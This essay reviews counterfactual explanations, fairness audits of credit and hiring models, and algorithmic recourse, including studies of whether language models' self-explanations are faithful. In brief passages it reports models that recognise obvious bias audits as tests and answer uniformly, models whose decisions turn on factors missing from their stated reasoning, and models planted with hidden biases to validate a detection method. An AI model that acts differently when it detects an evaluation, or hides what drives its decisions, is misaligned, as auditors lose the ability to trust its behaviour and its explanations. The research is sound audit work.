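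Cornacchia and colleagues call a switch from female to male a possible warning sign, which seems right, but a switch does not show that the model is discriminating. Working longer hours was among the changes that most often made a profile look male. If men in the data work longer hours and longer hours lead to higher pay, even an accurate model will have counterfactuals that look more male than the women they started from. The measure can also be out of line with the model's errors. After the correlated features were removed, the neural network had the largest gap of all ten models, at 92 points, but it came closest to recognising the same share of high earners among women as among men, with a difference of less than two points.

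The result also depends on the search method. For one of the models designed to reduce bias, the gap in the original income data was 8 points when an algorithm constructed new profiles and 54 points when it picked real people from the data. Someone who ran only the first search would have thought the model nearly free of the problem.

### Combining explanations with statistics

Wachter and colleagues preferred large-scale statistics to explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias. They cite a study in which choosing mainly features that people considered fair made algorithms slightly more racist and less accurate. Such a model could reassure an auditor who sees only reasonable-looking features in its explanations.

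Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations computed for a finished model cannot certify that it reasons fairly. This is compatible with the guarantee in *XAudit*. An auditor can determine whether a linear classifier is sensitive to region by querying it, because that depends only on which outputs it returns for which inputs. But the auditor can't determine from queries alone whether region is standing in for race, since that also depends on who lives where and who repays. A model's owner can also mislead auditors who rely on explanations.

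An auditor can, however, combine statistics with counterfactuals. With a representative sample of applications that includes each person's race, the auditor can first compare approval rates across racial groups. If there is a gap, the auditor can set every applicant's address to region A, run the model again and see how much of the gap remains. Whatever remains must come from salary, savings or another feature the lender uses.

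## When the model is a language model

The lender's model receives a list of separate entries, so an auditor can move an applicant to region A and leave everything else alone. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can instead decide on a résumé or a written application. A text has no fixed list of features to change one at a time, and the same facts can be worded in many ways. When asked, a language model can also state a counterfactual about itself, such as "I would have approved the applicant if she had $30,000 in the bank", but the statement may be false.

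### The smallest change to a text

Wachter and colleagues looked for the closest list of numbers that changes the output. For texts, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness with *edit distance*, the number of replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer text. A *minimal edit* is the edit with the smallest distance among those that change the model's decision.

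Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "$25,000 in the bank" to "$95,000" replaces one character, while changing it to "$30,000" replaces two, so adding $70,000 counts as a smaller change than adding $5,000. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that another model computes to represent a text's meaning. This helps with paraphrases, but it doesn't measure how hard the change would be for the applicant. They also don't claim that any edit they found is the smallest one overall, since nobody can run a model on every possible text.

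### Checking that an edit changes one thing

*Walk the Talk?* (2025), a paper on the faithfulness of language models' explanations, defines the kind of edit an auditor needs. The edit changes one concept, such as the applicant's gender, and keeps every other concept the same.

This is hard to do with words. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a name rarely signals only one attribute. Changing a name to signal a different race may also suggest a different income or education. One response is to vary the parts of an edit separately, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) did in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They gave five language models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories, education and skills. The models estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. But the versions differed in descriptions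 such as "decisive" and "empathetic" as well as in names, titles and pronouns, so the researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions. Where they could still detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

A language model may also give different answers to the same text, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it gives only weak evidence of the edit's effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original code, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and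 "b", which has no effect on what the code does. They also used other language models to screen out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted with any small rewording.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the models are very sensitive to wording. Even adding "Please answer this question" can make their answers less accurate. This is a good reason to compare the effect of an edit with the effect of harmless rewordings. If a loan decision flips as often when "she has" becomes "the applicant has" as when her savings change, the auditor can't attribute the flips to the change in savings.

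Another kind of edit deliberately lets a change in one concept affect others. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote structural causal models for three kinds of text, including CVs. They change one concept, work out its effects on the others, and have a language model write a new text with the original template and persona. The new text is a structural counterfactual, which they could produce because they had invented the causal model that generated the CVs. A lender rarely has such a model for a real applicant.

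### Testing a counterfactual that the model reports

When a language model reports a counterfactual about its own decision, it is only predicting what it would do, and someone has to edit the application and rerun the model to see what it does. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

The researchers kept the cases simple enough to find the smallest change exactly. In one task, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers could describe each one in words and record the model's decision. The test then had four steps.

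1. Give the model a case and record its decision.
2. Ask it to change the case so that it would decide differently. In one version of the test any change would do, and in the other the model had to make the smallest change.
3. Give the changed case to the same model in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer, and record whether the decision flips.
4. Compare the change with the smallest one that would have flipped the decision.

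When any change was acceptable, the seven models' answers to the income question flipped their decisions 97 percent of the time on average. But across the income, house price and heart disease tasks, they found the smallest change that would flip the decision in only 2.9 percent of cases. OpenAI's o3 flipped its decision every time, but often with a much larger change than necessary. Asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, in 46 percent of cases.

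When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models found it more often, in 14.9 percent of cases, but most of their answers did not flip the decision. On the income question, only 36 percent did. In the loan example, a model that wasn't asked for the smallest change would answer, "I would have approved her with a million dollars in the bank", which is true but gives her almost no information. A model that was asked for it would answer, "I would have approved her with $27,000", which is false, and she would find this out only after saving the $2,000.

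The models' arithmetic was not the main problem, since o3 could always pick the closest of four cases to a given one. Their decisions were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. The models may have failed because they were not predicting their own decisions. None of 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B included a check of whether a change would alter the model's own decision. Instructing the model to check this raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

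Kalyvas and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary text, asking ten models to edit movie reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that flipped the decision, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success and a model's general ability. The difference may be due to the tasks, because replacing "terrible" with "great" is easier than finding the exact age at which a prediction changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the key evidence before editing it. The resulting edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked. But they flipped the decision less often, so an auditor who judged edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

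Newer models may do better than these. But there is still little reason to rely on a reported counterfactual without checking whether it flips the decision, since the check takes only another run or two of the model.

### Predicting other decisions from an explanation

Most explanations that language models give are looser than a single counterfactual, but one can still test whether they help someone predict what the model will do in other cases, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

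Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on a real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as

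(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent removes a third of the errors. The explanations actually removed 11 to 37 percent of the errors, so they contained information about how the models decide. But 5 to 15 percent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

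It isn't clear whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. In the same study, a model's own explanation improved predictions by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each predicted the other as well as itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find an advantage for models trained to explain themselves. The disagreement probably matters little to an auditor, because even the favourable result leaves most of the predictors' errors in place.

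### An audit of lending decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used edited texts to look for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

A language model first reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion. It then writes two versions of each application, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The model under audit decides both. If the factor has no effect, then among pairs with different decisions, each version should get the better decision about half the time. When the split is clearly uneven, another model checks whether the audited model's reasoning cited the factor. The researchers report a factor as unstated if the reasoning cited it in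 at most 30 percent of the pairs with different decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as less important than good credit in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task, by up to about 3 points.

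To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted hidden biases in one model, and the method found 85 percent of them. A language model also screened the edits and rejected 42 percent of the proposed factors because their edits changed something else too. Some flawed edits still got through, including one that gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia. An unstated factor isn't necessarily unfair. Mayne and colleagues found in 2026 that changes in race, sex or age did not make explanations of income predictions more misleading than usual. The two results are compatible, since a shift of 3 points changes too few decisions to make many predictions wrong, but it could still affect a lot of people if a large lender used the model.

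These findings may not hold for newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups after correction for the number of tests, though the lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out small effects. They also found that an obvious audit can be uninformative. When four applications differed only in names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time, and usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias when asked. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of different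 quality.

### From a tested edit to advice

Editing a text and running the model again can support an audit, because the result shows how the model behaves regardless of the explanation it generates. It is much weaker support for advice. An edit that raises the applicant's salary in the text leaves her savings unchanged, just as a Wachter-style counterfactual does. An edit may also change only the writing style. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task, a more formal tone raised approvals by 3 to 4 points in two models. Writing more formally might therefore get an applicant a loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

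The reasons a model gives can also vary with the group. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its income level, which they kept similar. One of their four small models, Mistral-7B, refused almost the same share of applications in both versions. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighbourhood, so an applicant there would have had a longer list of things to fix, with the same finances.

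Arunkumar measured how often explanations by language models could lead to a different decision. The decisions came from fixed rules, such as those for public housing, and 20 models explained the refusals. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the decision without changing what the person had asked for. When several rules could apply, explanations from the five most advanced models passed 92 to 99 percent of the time, while those from some smaller models failed in most cases. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct predicted which explanations would pass no better than chance. A strong language model could identify them, but only when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

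Even a pass overstates how useful the explanation is, because an explanation can pass without saying which change to make, and the advice as written worked less often. Arunkumar concludes that explanations of this kind should be built from the rules themselves. When a language model makes the decision, there may be no such rules. A lender would have to work out what the applicant's next application would look like if she followed the advice, and run the model on it several times before recommending anything.

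## What a person can act on

A recommendation is useful only if the applicant can carry it out, and it should ask no more of her than it has to. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned these two requirements into an optimisation problem, which Karimi and colleagues later extended to causal recourse:

minimise cost(a; x) over the actions a in A(x),

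subject to f(x + a) = "accept".

The list of the person's features is x, the classifier is f, and an action a is a list of changes to add to x. A(x) is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the person's current features. For example, someone without a PhD can get one, but someone who has one can't lose it. Someone with five credit cards can go down to three, but the number must stay whole.

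For a linear classifier, Ustun and colleagues solve this problem by integer programming, which took less than a tenth of a second per person. The solver either returns the easiest permitted action or proves that none works. An ordinary search for counterfactuals can't prove this, because it may have missed an action. Running the solver repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features it has just changed, produces a list of alternatives that Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. For the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, the flipset would include a $5,000 deposit and, if a raise did not affect savings, a $25,000 raise.

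### Features that change only through others

Karimi and colleagues sort features into three kinds. An *immutable* feature, such as race, stays the same whatever the person does. An *actionable* feature, such as a bank balance, is one she can change directly. The third kind can change, but only through changes to other features. For example, a person can't set her own credit score, but it may rise if she earns or saves more.

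This sorting requires a causal model. If no feature affected any other, a feature could change only when someone acted on it directly, so every feature that was not actionable would stay fixed. Suppose the applicant has no spare money and nobody to give her any, so her balance can grow only through her pay. An adviser who lists the balance as actionable may recommend a $5,000 deposit that she cannot make, while one who lists it as immutable will ask for a $25,000 raise. If the adviser knows that salary affects savings, a $10,000 raise is enough, because her balance will grow with her pay.

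Karimi and colleagues add that the causes of an immutable feature have to be off limits too, since acting on them would change it. Whether an action is possible can also depend on other features, or on what the person does first. In one of their examples, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure.

### Feasible actions and plausible people

An action is *feasible* if the person can do it, whereas a profile is *plausible* if someone with that profile could realistically exist. Karimi and colleagues point out that the data may well contain someone very like the applicant but with a higher credit score. That profile is plausible, but "raise your credit score" is not a feasible action.

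A person may also be able to reach a profile that is rare in the data. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated for the loan example, people who earn $75,000 have $22,500 in the bank on average, with a standard deviation of $2,500. Only about one in 740 of them has $30,000 or more. A search that stays where the data are dense might therefore rule out the $5,000 deposit, although the applicant could make it next week if her aunt helped. Models may be less reliable for rare profiles, but a profile's frequency is weak evidence about whether a particular person can reach it.

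### When nothing the person can do will help

Suppose the lender also takes $100,000 off the score of anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, and the applicant defaulted once as a student. Her score falls to $100,000. Suppose she could get a raise of at most $20,000 and a gift of at most $10,000. The raise would add $50,000 to her score once her savings grew with it, and the gift would add another $50,000, for a total of $200,000. A higher salary or more savings always raises the score, so a smaller raise or gift could not do better, and she therefore has no recourse.

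The proof that she has no recourse depends on the limits set on each change. If a raise could be any size, she would technically have recourse, because a $50,000 raise would get her to the threshold. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, to avoid declaring recourse impossible too easily, and say that unrealistic demands will then show up as very high values of the cost function.

With a more complicated model, a larger change to a feature isn't always better, so checking only the largest possible changes is not enough. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) instead list every profile a person could reach (the *reachable set*) and run the model on each one. The person has recourse if the model accepts any of these profiles, and her prediction is *fixed* if it refuses them all. If the list is incomplete and contains only refusals, the result is inconclusive.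 The list can get very long, so Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that people can change independently of one another, list the possibilities for each group, and combine them. The reachable sets do not depend on the model, so an auditor can reuse them to test any number of models.

In one small example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate rule refuses people who have applied before and are at least 60. The data include 42 such people, 15 of whom repaid, and none of them can change either feature to get approved.

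One can sometimes show, without running the model, that an applicant has recourse. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid, and 30 of them have profiles that the applicant could reach. A model that refused every profile within her reach would wrongly refuse at least those 30, or 3 percent of the people who repaid. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 3 percent of them must therefore give her recourse.

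Kothari and colleagues tested models on three sets of credit data. They used only constraints that hold for everybody, for example, that people don't get younger and that as an account history gets longer, its holder gets older. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of test on the same data. The table shows the share of refused people whose predictions were fixed. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

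| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost, Kothari and colleagues | XGBoost, Cheon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

The two papers' results agree for logistic regression and random forests but not for XGBoost, presumably because the XGBoost models were fitted differently. The share of people without recourse can therefore more than double even when the data and type of model are the same. Kothari and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this variation. On the home equity data, their random forest and XGBoost model were about equally accurate, so a lender could choose XGBoost and leave fewer people without recourse.

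These figures probably understate the problem, because real applicants face limits that the tests left out. Kothari and colleagues say that such a test can show that a model leaves some people no way to change its decision, but can't rule this out. Their method also works only on features with a limited number of possible values, and it does not cover uncertain effects, such as how much of a raise someone will save.

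Methods not built for this kind of proof can be badly wrong. On the home equity data, Ustun and colleagues' method gave 41 percent of the people refused by logistic regression an action that broke at least one constraint, because it could not handle constraints linking several features. With only simple constraints, about 99 percent appeared to have recourse, but the true figure was 78 percent. For the XGBoost model, the popular method DiCE returned impossible actions for 42 percent of refused people and nothing for another 43 percent, about half of whom did have recourse.

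Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues note that people should not be able to evade a system for detecting harmful content by changing a few features. In lending, however, a fixed refusal can perpetuate itself because the applicant never gets a chance to show that the model is wrong.

When a person has no recourse, the developer can often remove the cause. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on records of 30,000 people, varying a setting that makes the model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but the versions that used many features gave everyone recourse, while the sparser ones left some people without it. The cause was a feature recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted, and they suggest replacing it with whether the person has defaulted *recently*. With that change, the applicant in the loan example would have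 to wait until her old default no longer counted, and would then need the same $10,000 raise or $5,000 deposit as before.

### Reasons that no change would remedy

US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose these reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. They then list the highest-scoring features, usually up to four, in the letter to the applicant.

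A feature can contribute a lot to a refusal even if the person cannot reverse the refusal by changing it. Cheon and colleagues define a feature's *responsiveness score* as the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to acceptance. For example, a model might refuse a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, but accept her if she had two loans or none, though not one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1, while her age scores 0.

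On the home equity data with logistic regression, 41 percent of refused people could have gained acceptance by changing one feature. Another 37 percent needed to change several at once, and for the remaining 22 percent no change would have worked. All of them received a list of reasons, but for 77 percent of people the SHAP list included no feature that would have reversed the decision on its own. For LIME, the figure was 93 percent.

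These results sound worse than they are, because no list could have passed the test for the 59 percent of people who had no such feature, and the test also fails a list whose features would have worked together. Among the 41 percent who did have such a feature, SHAP named one for about 55 percent and LIME for about 18 percent, which is still poor for lists that people may take as advice. Leaving out features that nobody can change lowered SHAP's failures only from 77 to 70 percent.

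A letter that names the right feature may still not say how to change it. In a further test with an XGBoost model, one person was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have accepted them at 66 percent, but not at 55 percent. For another person, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have secured the loan was a drop of at least $581. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a relationship or be allowed to. They may be right about lenders, since this was a research model, but the example shows that ordinary training can produce one.

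Cheon and colleagues would list only responsive features. When a prediction is fixed, they suggest the lender could withhold the explanation and notify the developers or a regulator instead. This protects people from false hope, but it seems wrong for anyone who might want to contest the decision. In one of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everybody over 60, whatever their savings. A 62-year-old can't change her age, but she would surely want to know that it was why the model refused her. It would be better to tell her that, and to add that no change she could make would help.

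### How hard a change is

When several actions would work, the cost function decides which one the lender recommends. Ustun and colleagues measure cost by how far a person would have to move up or down the ranking of people on each feature. For choosing which options to show someone, they use the sum over features of

log((1 − old rank) / (1 − new rank)),

where the rank is the share of people with a lower value. By this formula, going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than six times as much as going from the 50th to the 55th.

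An audit can measure how difficult recourse is by finding the easiest action that would change a person's decision and taking the largest percentile shift it requires in any feature. In one experiment, two credit models each accepted a tenth of applicants. One was trained on data from all age groups, and the other on the same data without people under 35. Young adults typically needed a shift of 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. Almost all of them might count as having recourse under both models, so reporting only whether they had recourse would hide the difference.

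Percentiles don't depend on units, but they describe how values are spread across a population, not how hard they are to change. Barocas and colleagues think the natural measure of a change is the money, effort or time it takes. They compare earning $5,000 more with staying six months longer in the same job. If earning more would take six months of gruelling work, the person might as well stay in her job for that time. If she needs the loan now and could move to a better-paid job straight away, earning more is the better advice.

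Their example also shows that people act on features only indirectly. "Increase your income" might mean working more hours, asking for a raise or finding a new employer, and these affect other features differently. Suppose the lender's score includes $3,000 for each year in the current job, and that the applicant has been in hers for five years and still scores $200,000 in total. A new job that pays $10,000 more would add $25,000 once her savings had grown, but she would lose the $15,000 for her years of service. Her score would then be $210,000, and the lender would refuse her. If she stayed for another year, a raise of only $8,800 would be enough. An applicant told only about her income may not know that changing jobs could count against her.

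A change can be harder for some people than for others, and it may also affect other parts of their lives. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants a new job for its better health insurance. That person is unlikely to stay in their current job to improve a credit application. A raise, however, is worth having whether or not it leads to a loan, so it may be a better recommendation than its difficulty suggests.

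A lender could give better advice if it knew about people's health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since advice meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up their privacy. They accept that people sometimes make this trade willingly, as when they confide in a lawyer. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a duty to act in the client's interest.

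### Asking applicants what they can do

One response is to allow for uncertainty about how difficult each change would be for the user. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) presents a method that optimises recommendations when this difficulty, expressed as a cost function, is unknown and differs between users. It reports that the method satisfied many more users than comparable methods did.

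A lender can also ask applicants what they are able to change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that applicants mark the features they can't change and rank the others by difficulty before the lender computes any advice. Applicants then disclose much less than a full account of their lives. The advice never includes a feature the applicant has ruled out, and it is less likely to include one she has ranked as hard to change.

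They tested the effect on simulated loan applicants who could in principle change four features: income, savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. For each applicant, they ruled out changes to randomly chosen features. They used two methods to find actions. One searched for the best action using the true causal equations, and the resulting profile had to be at least as common in the data as the applicant's original one. The other used a trained neural network, which is much faster and favors plausible profiles but doesn't require them.

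| Features the person can change | Exact search: accepted | Neural network: accepted | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only two features, the exact search found no suitable advice for almost half of them. The strict plausibility test explains part of this. The $5,000 deposit would also fail that test, because it makes the applicant's balance more unusual for her salary. Without the test, more people had recourse, but the share still fell as people ruled out changing more features. The average effort the advice required rose only slightly, but that average leaves out everyone for whom the search found nothing.

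Personalisation did not cause these failures. A lender that ignored people's limits would have reported success for 96 percent of them, but many would have received advice they could not follow. Rankings alone did not reduce the success of the exact search. But for between 39 and 49 percent of people, its advice still included at least one of the changes they found hardest, compared with 61 percent when the search ignored the rankings. If those changes were really impossible for them, they could not have followed the advice.

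The limits on what people can change can also differ between groups. Budde and colleagues assigned each simulated person a race at random, so race had no effect on anyone's finances. They then let each person change only two features, and race strongly influenced which two. This alone gave non-white applicants more demanding and less plausible recommendations. Non-white women fared worst, because women already faced more demanding recommendations. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed the gap between races. Because they sampled all of these limits from distributions they had chosen, the experiment doesn't measure how large the gaps are among real borrowers.

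Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer honestly, since someone who lies will only get worse advice. That seems reasonable as long as advice is all people get. But Budde and colleagues also suggest that governments could help people who have no feasible action, and acknowledge that this would give people a reason to exaggerate.

Even when people answer honestly about what they can change, their answers may not settle what they can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach, which judges recommendations by whether people have a real opportunity to carry them out. They describe a woman who dismisses advice to get more education because her community would frown on it. If she marks education as impossible, a personalised system will never mention it again. Under the capability approach, one would at least ask whether the obstacle is her own choice or a social pressure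 that limits her freedom. They are also wary of withholding advice that looks too demanding, because the lender seldom knows enough to judge and people may conclude that they have fewer options than they do. A system could address both concerns by letting people rule out features and still see what they have ruled out.

### Objections to recourse as a standard

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano gave perhaps the main ethical defence of recourse, which Sullivan and Verreault-Julien summarise. People make plans in which one step depends on another. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to look after her family. If she can count on being able to reverse a refusal, she can make plans like this without depending on other people's discretion.

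Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the view that this makes recourse the best thing an explanation can provide. In *Explanation Hacking*, they imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of her age. The bank could tell her either that it would have approved the loan if she were five to ten years younger, or that it would have done so if she had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. Only the second explanation offers recourse, but it hides the main reason for the refusal and makes the refusal look like her responsibility.

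Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The fire might have spread less if the tenants had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping books and furniture there, and the tenants could act on this in their next home. But it would be absurd for the landlord to tell them this, because the landlord was at fault. They argue that recourse similarly takes for granted that the model is fair. Telling someone they should have been an engineer rather than a teacher ignores the barriers to changing careers, and telling them to cut inessential spending requires someone to decide whether donations to a church are essential.

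Their alternative is to aim first at understanding by giving people the main reasons for a decision, whether or not they can act on them. They argue that this can also help people plan, since it is useful to know which options are closed. That is true, but if the 65-year-old could get the loan by paying off her debt, an explanation that mentioned only her age would keep her from getting it. As with the bonus for region A, it would be better to give her both the reason and the advice.

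Other objections concern who gets recourse. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) argues that offering recourse may be unethical if the provider can't guarantee it to everyone. Applied strictly, this would deny useful advice to the 78 percent of people in the home equity data who had recourse because the other 22 percent did not. It seems better to treat the objection as a reason to fix the model, for instance by letting old defaults lapse. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that most methods advise each person in isolation, although many people may be seeking recourse from the same provider. A lender with money for only ten more loans can't truthfully tell a hundred applicants that the same deposit will get each of them a loan.

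Recourse can leave applicants worse off. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a lender that can ask people to improve before it accepts them. The lender gives some people it would otherwise have refused a chance to qualify, but it also imposes conditions on some people it would otherwise have accepted outright. Making improvement more productive does not necessarily help applicants, because the lender may respond by demanding more. The lender also offers recourse only when it benefits, so some applicants may never receive an offer. According to the paper, this is likely to add to pressure for making recourse compulsory.

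## Changing the decision or changing the facts

An applicant can sometimes get a better decision without changing the outcome the model is built to predict. Suppose the applicant who needs $5,000 more in the bank borrows it from a friend, applies again, and pays it back once the lender has approved her. Her score would reach the threshold, but she would be no more likely to repay the loan.

### Commits and degrees

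*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In the company's past data, the people it invited often had a master's degree in the subject or, if they were self-taught, were very active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A refused applicant could therefore earn a master's degree or make regular *commits* (saved changes to code) on GitHub. Some tools generate commits automatically every day.

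The model's target is whether the applicant is qualified. *Acceptance* means that the prediction changes to the favourable one, and *improvement* means that the target itself changes favourably. *Gaming* means obtaining acceptance without improvement. If the degree and the automatic commits would each get the applicant an interview, the degree leads to both acceptance and improvement, while the commits are gaming. She could also improve without being accepted, for instance by learning a lot in a job that the model's features don't cover.

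Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction precise by treating a person's response to a model as an intervention in a structural causal model that includes the target. They also use a hiring example, in which applicants contribute more to open-source software. This makes them more skilled if people become skilled by contributing, but not if skill is just what leads people to contribute. Records showing that skilled programmers contribute more would fit either account, so a company can't tell from them whether it is encouraging gaming or improvement. Intuition can be wrong too. Miller and colleagues mention evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive.

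They prove that the problem can't be avoided, because anyone with a reliable procedure for designing classifiers that lead people to improve could use it to work out which variables cause which.

### Why accurate models use more than causes

A feature can help predict the target because it affects the target, as a degree affects skill, or because the target affects it, as skill may affect GitHub activity. The feature and the target can also share a cause. König and colleagues (2021) give the example of an insurer that can't observe how defensively people drive but knows who owns a minivan. If defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, the model will predict fewer claims from minivan owners. A reckless driver who buys a minivan will then look safer to the model without driving any differently.

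A model trained to make few mistakes will use any of these features that help. In the equations König and colleagues wrote for the hospital that screens visitors for Covid, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91 percent are free of Covid, compared with 9 percent of the unvaccinated, and symptoms correctly indicate whether someone is infected 95 percent of the time. A model that used only vaccination, the cause, would be wrong about 9 percent of visitors. The best model that also uses symptoms, an effect, is wrong about 5 percent.

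Real data show a similar pattern. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks, each with data from several populations. Models that used all the available features were always more accurate than models restricted to causes of the target, even on populations they had not been trained on. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the study did not check whether the relationship between its causal features and the target was stable across populations, and for several of those features it was not. But it also calls the result unsurprising, because non-causal features can be stable and informative. So a company has good reason to use GitHub activity to predict skill. However, testing a model on a new population does not show how well it would work once applicants started generating commits to get interviews.

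### Changing the model or changing the advice

The company could stop using GitHub activity to remove the temptation to fake it. In the hospital example, the corresponding change would nearly double the errors. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows that a decision maker may need more than one rule to predict accurately, encourage people to improve, and estimate the true effect of each feature.

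These aims don't always conflict. Insurers often charge drivers less if they have taken a driving course. If those drivers are safer only because careful people choose to take the course, the discount may attract reckless drivers who stay reckless. If the course teaches people to drive safely, the discount still reflects their lower risk and also prevents accidents. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a decision maker who doesn't know which is true can find out by publishing different rules and observing how people respond and what happens to them afterwards.

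A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only an effect of the target. Miller and colleagues show that this happens when the easiest way to change the effect is to change its cause. For example, if the company counted only commits that experienced programmers had reviewed and approved, many applicants might find it easiest to learn to program.

König and colleagues propose leaving features like GitHub activity in the model and restricting the advice instead. The company could then keep using the feature to make predictions without recommending that anyone manipulate it.

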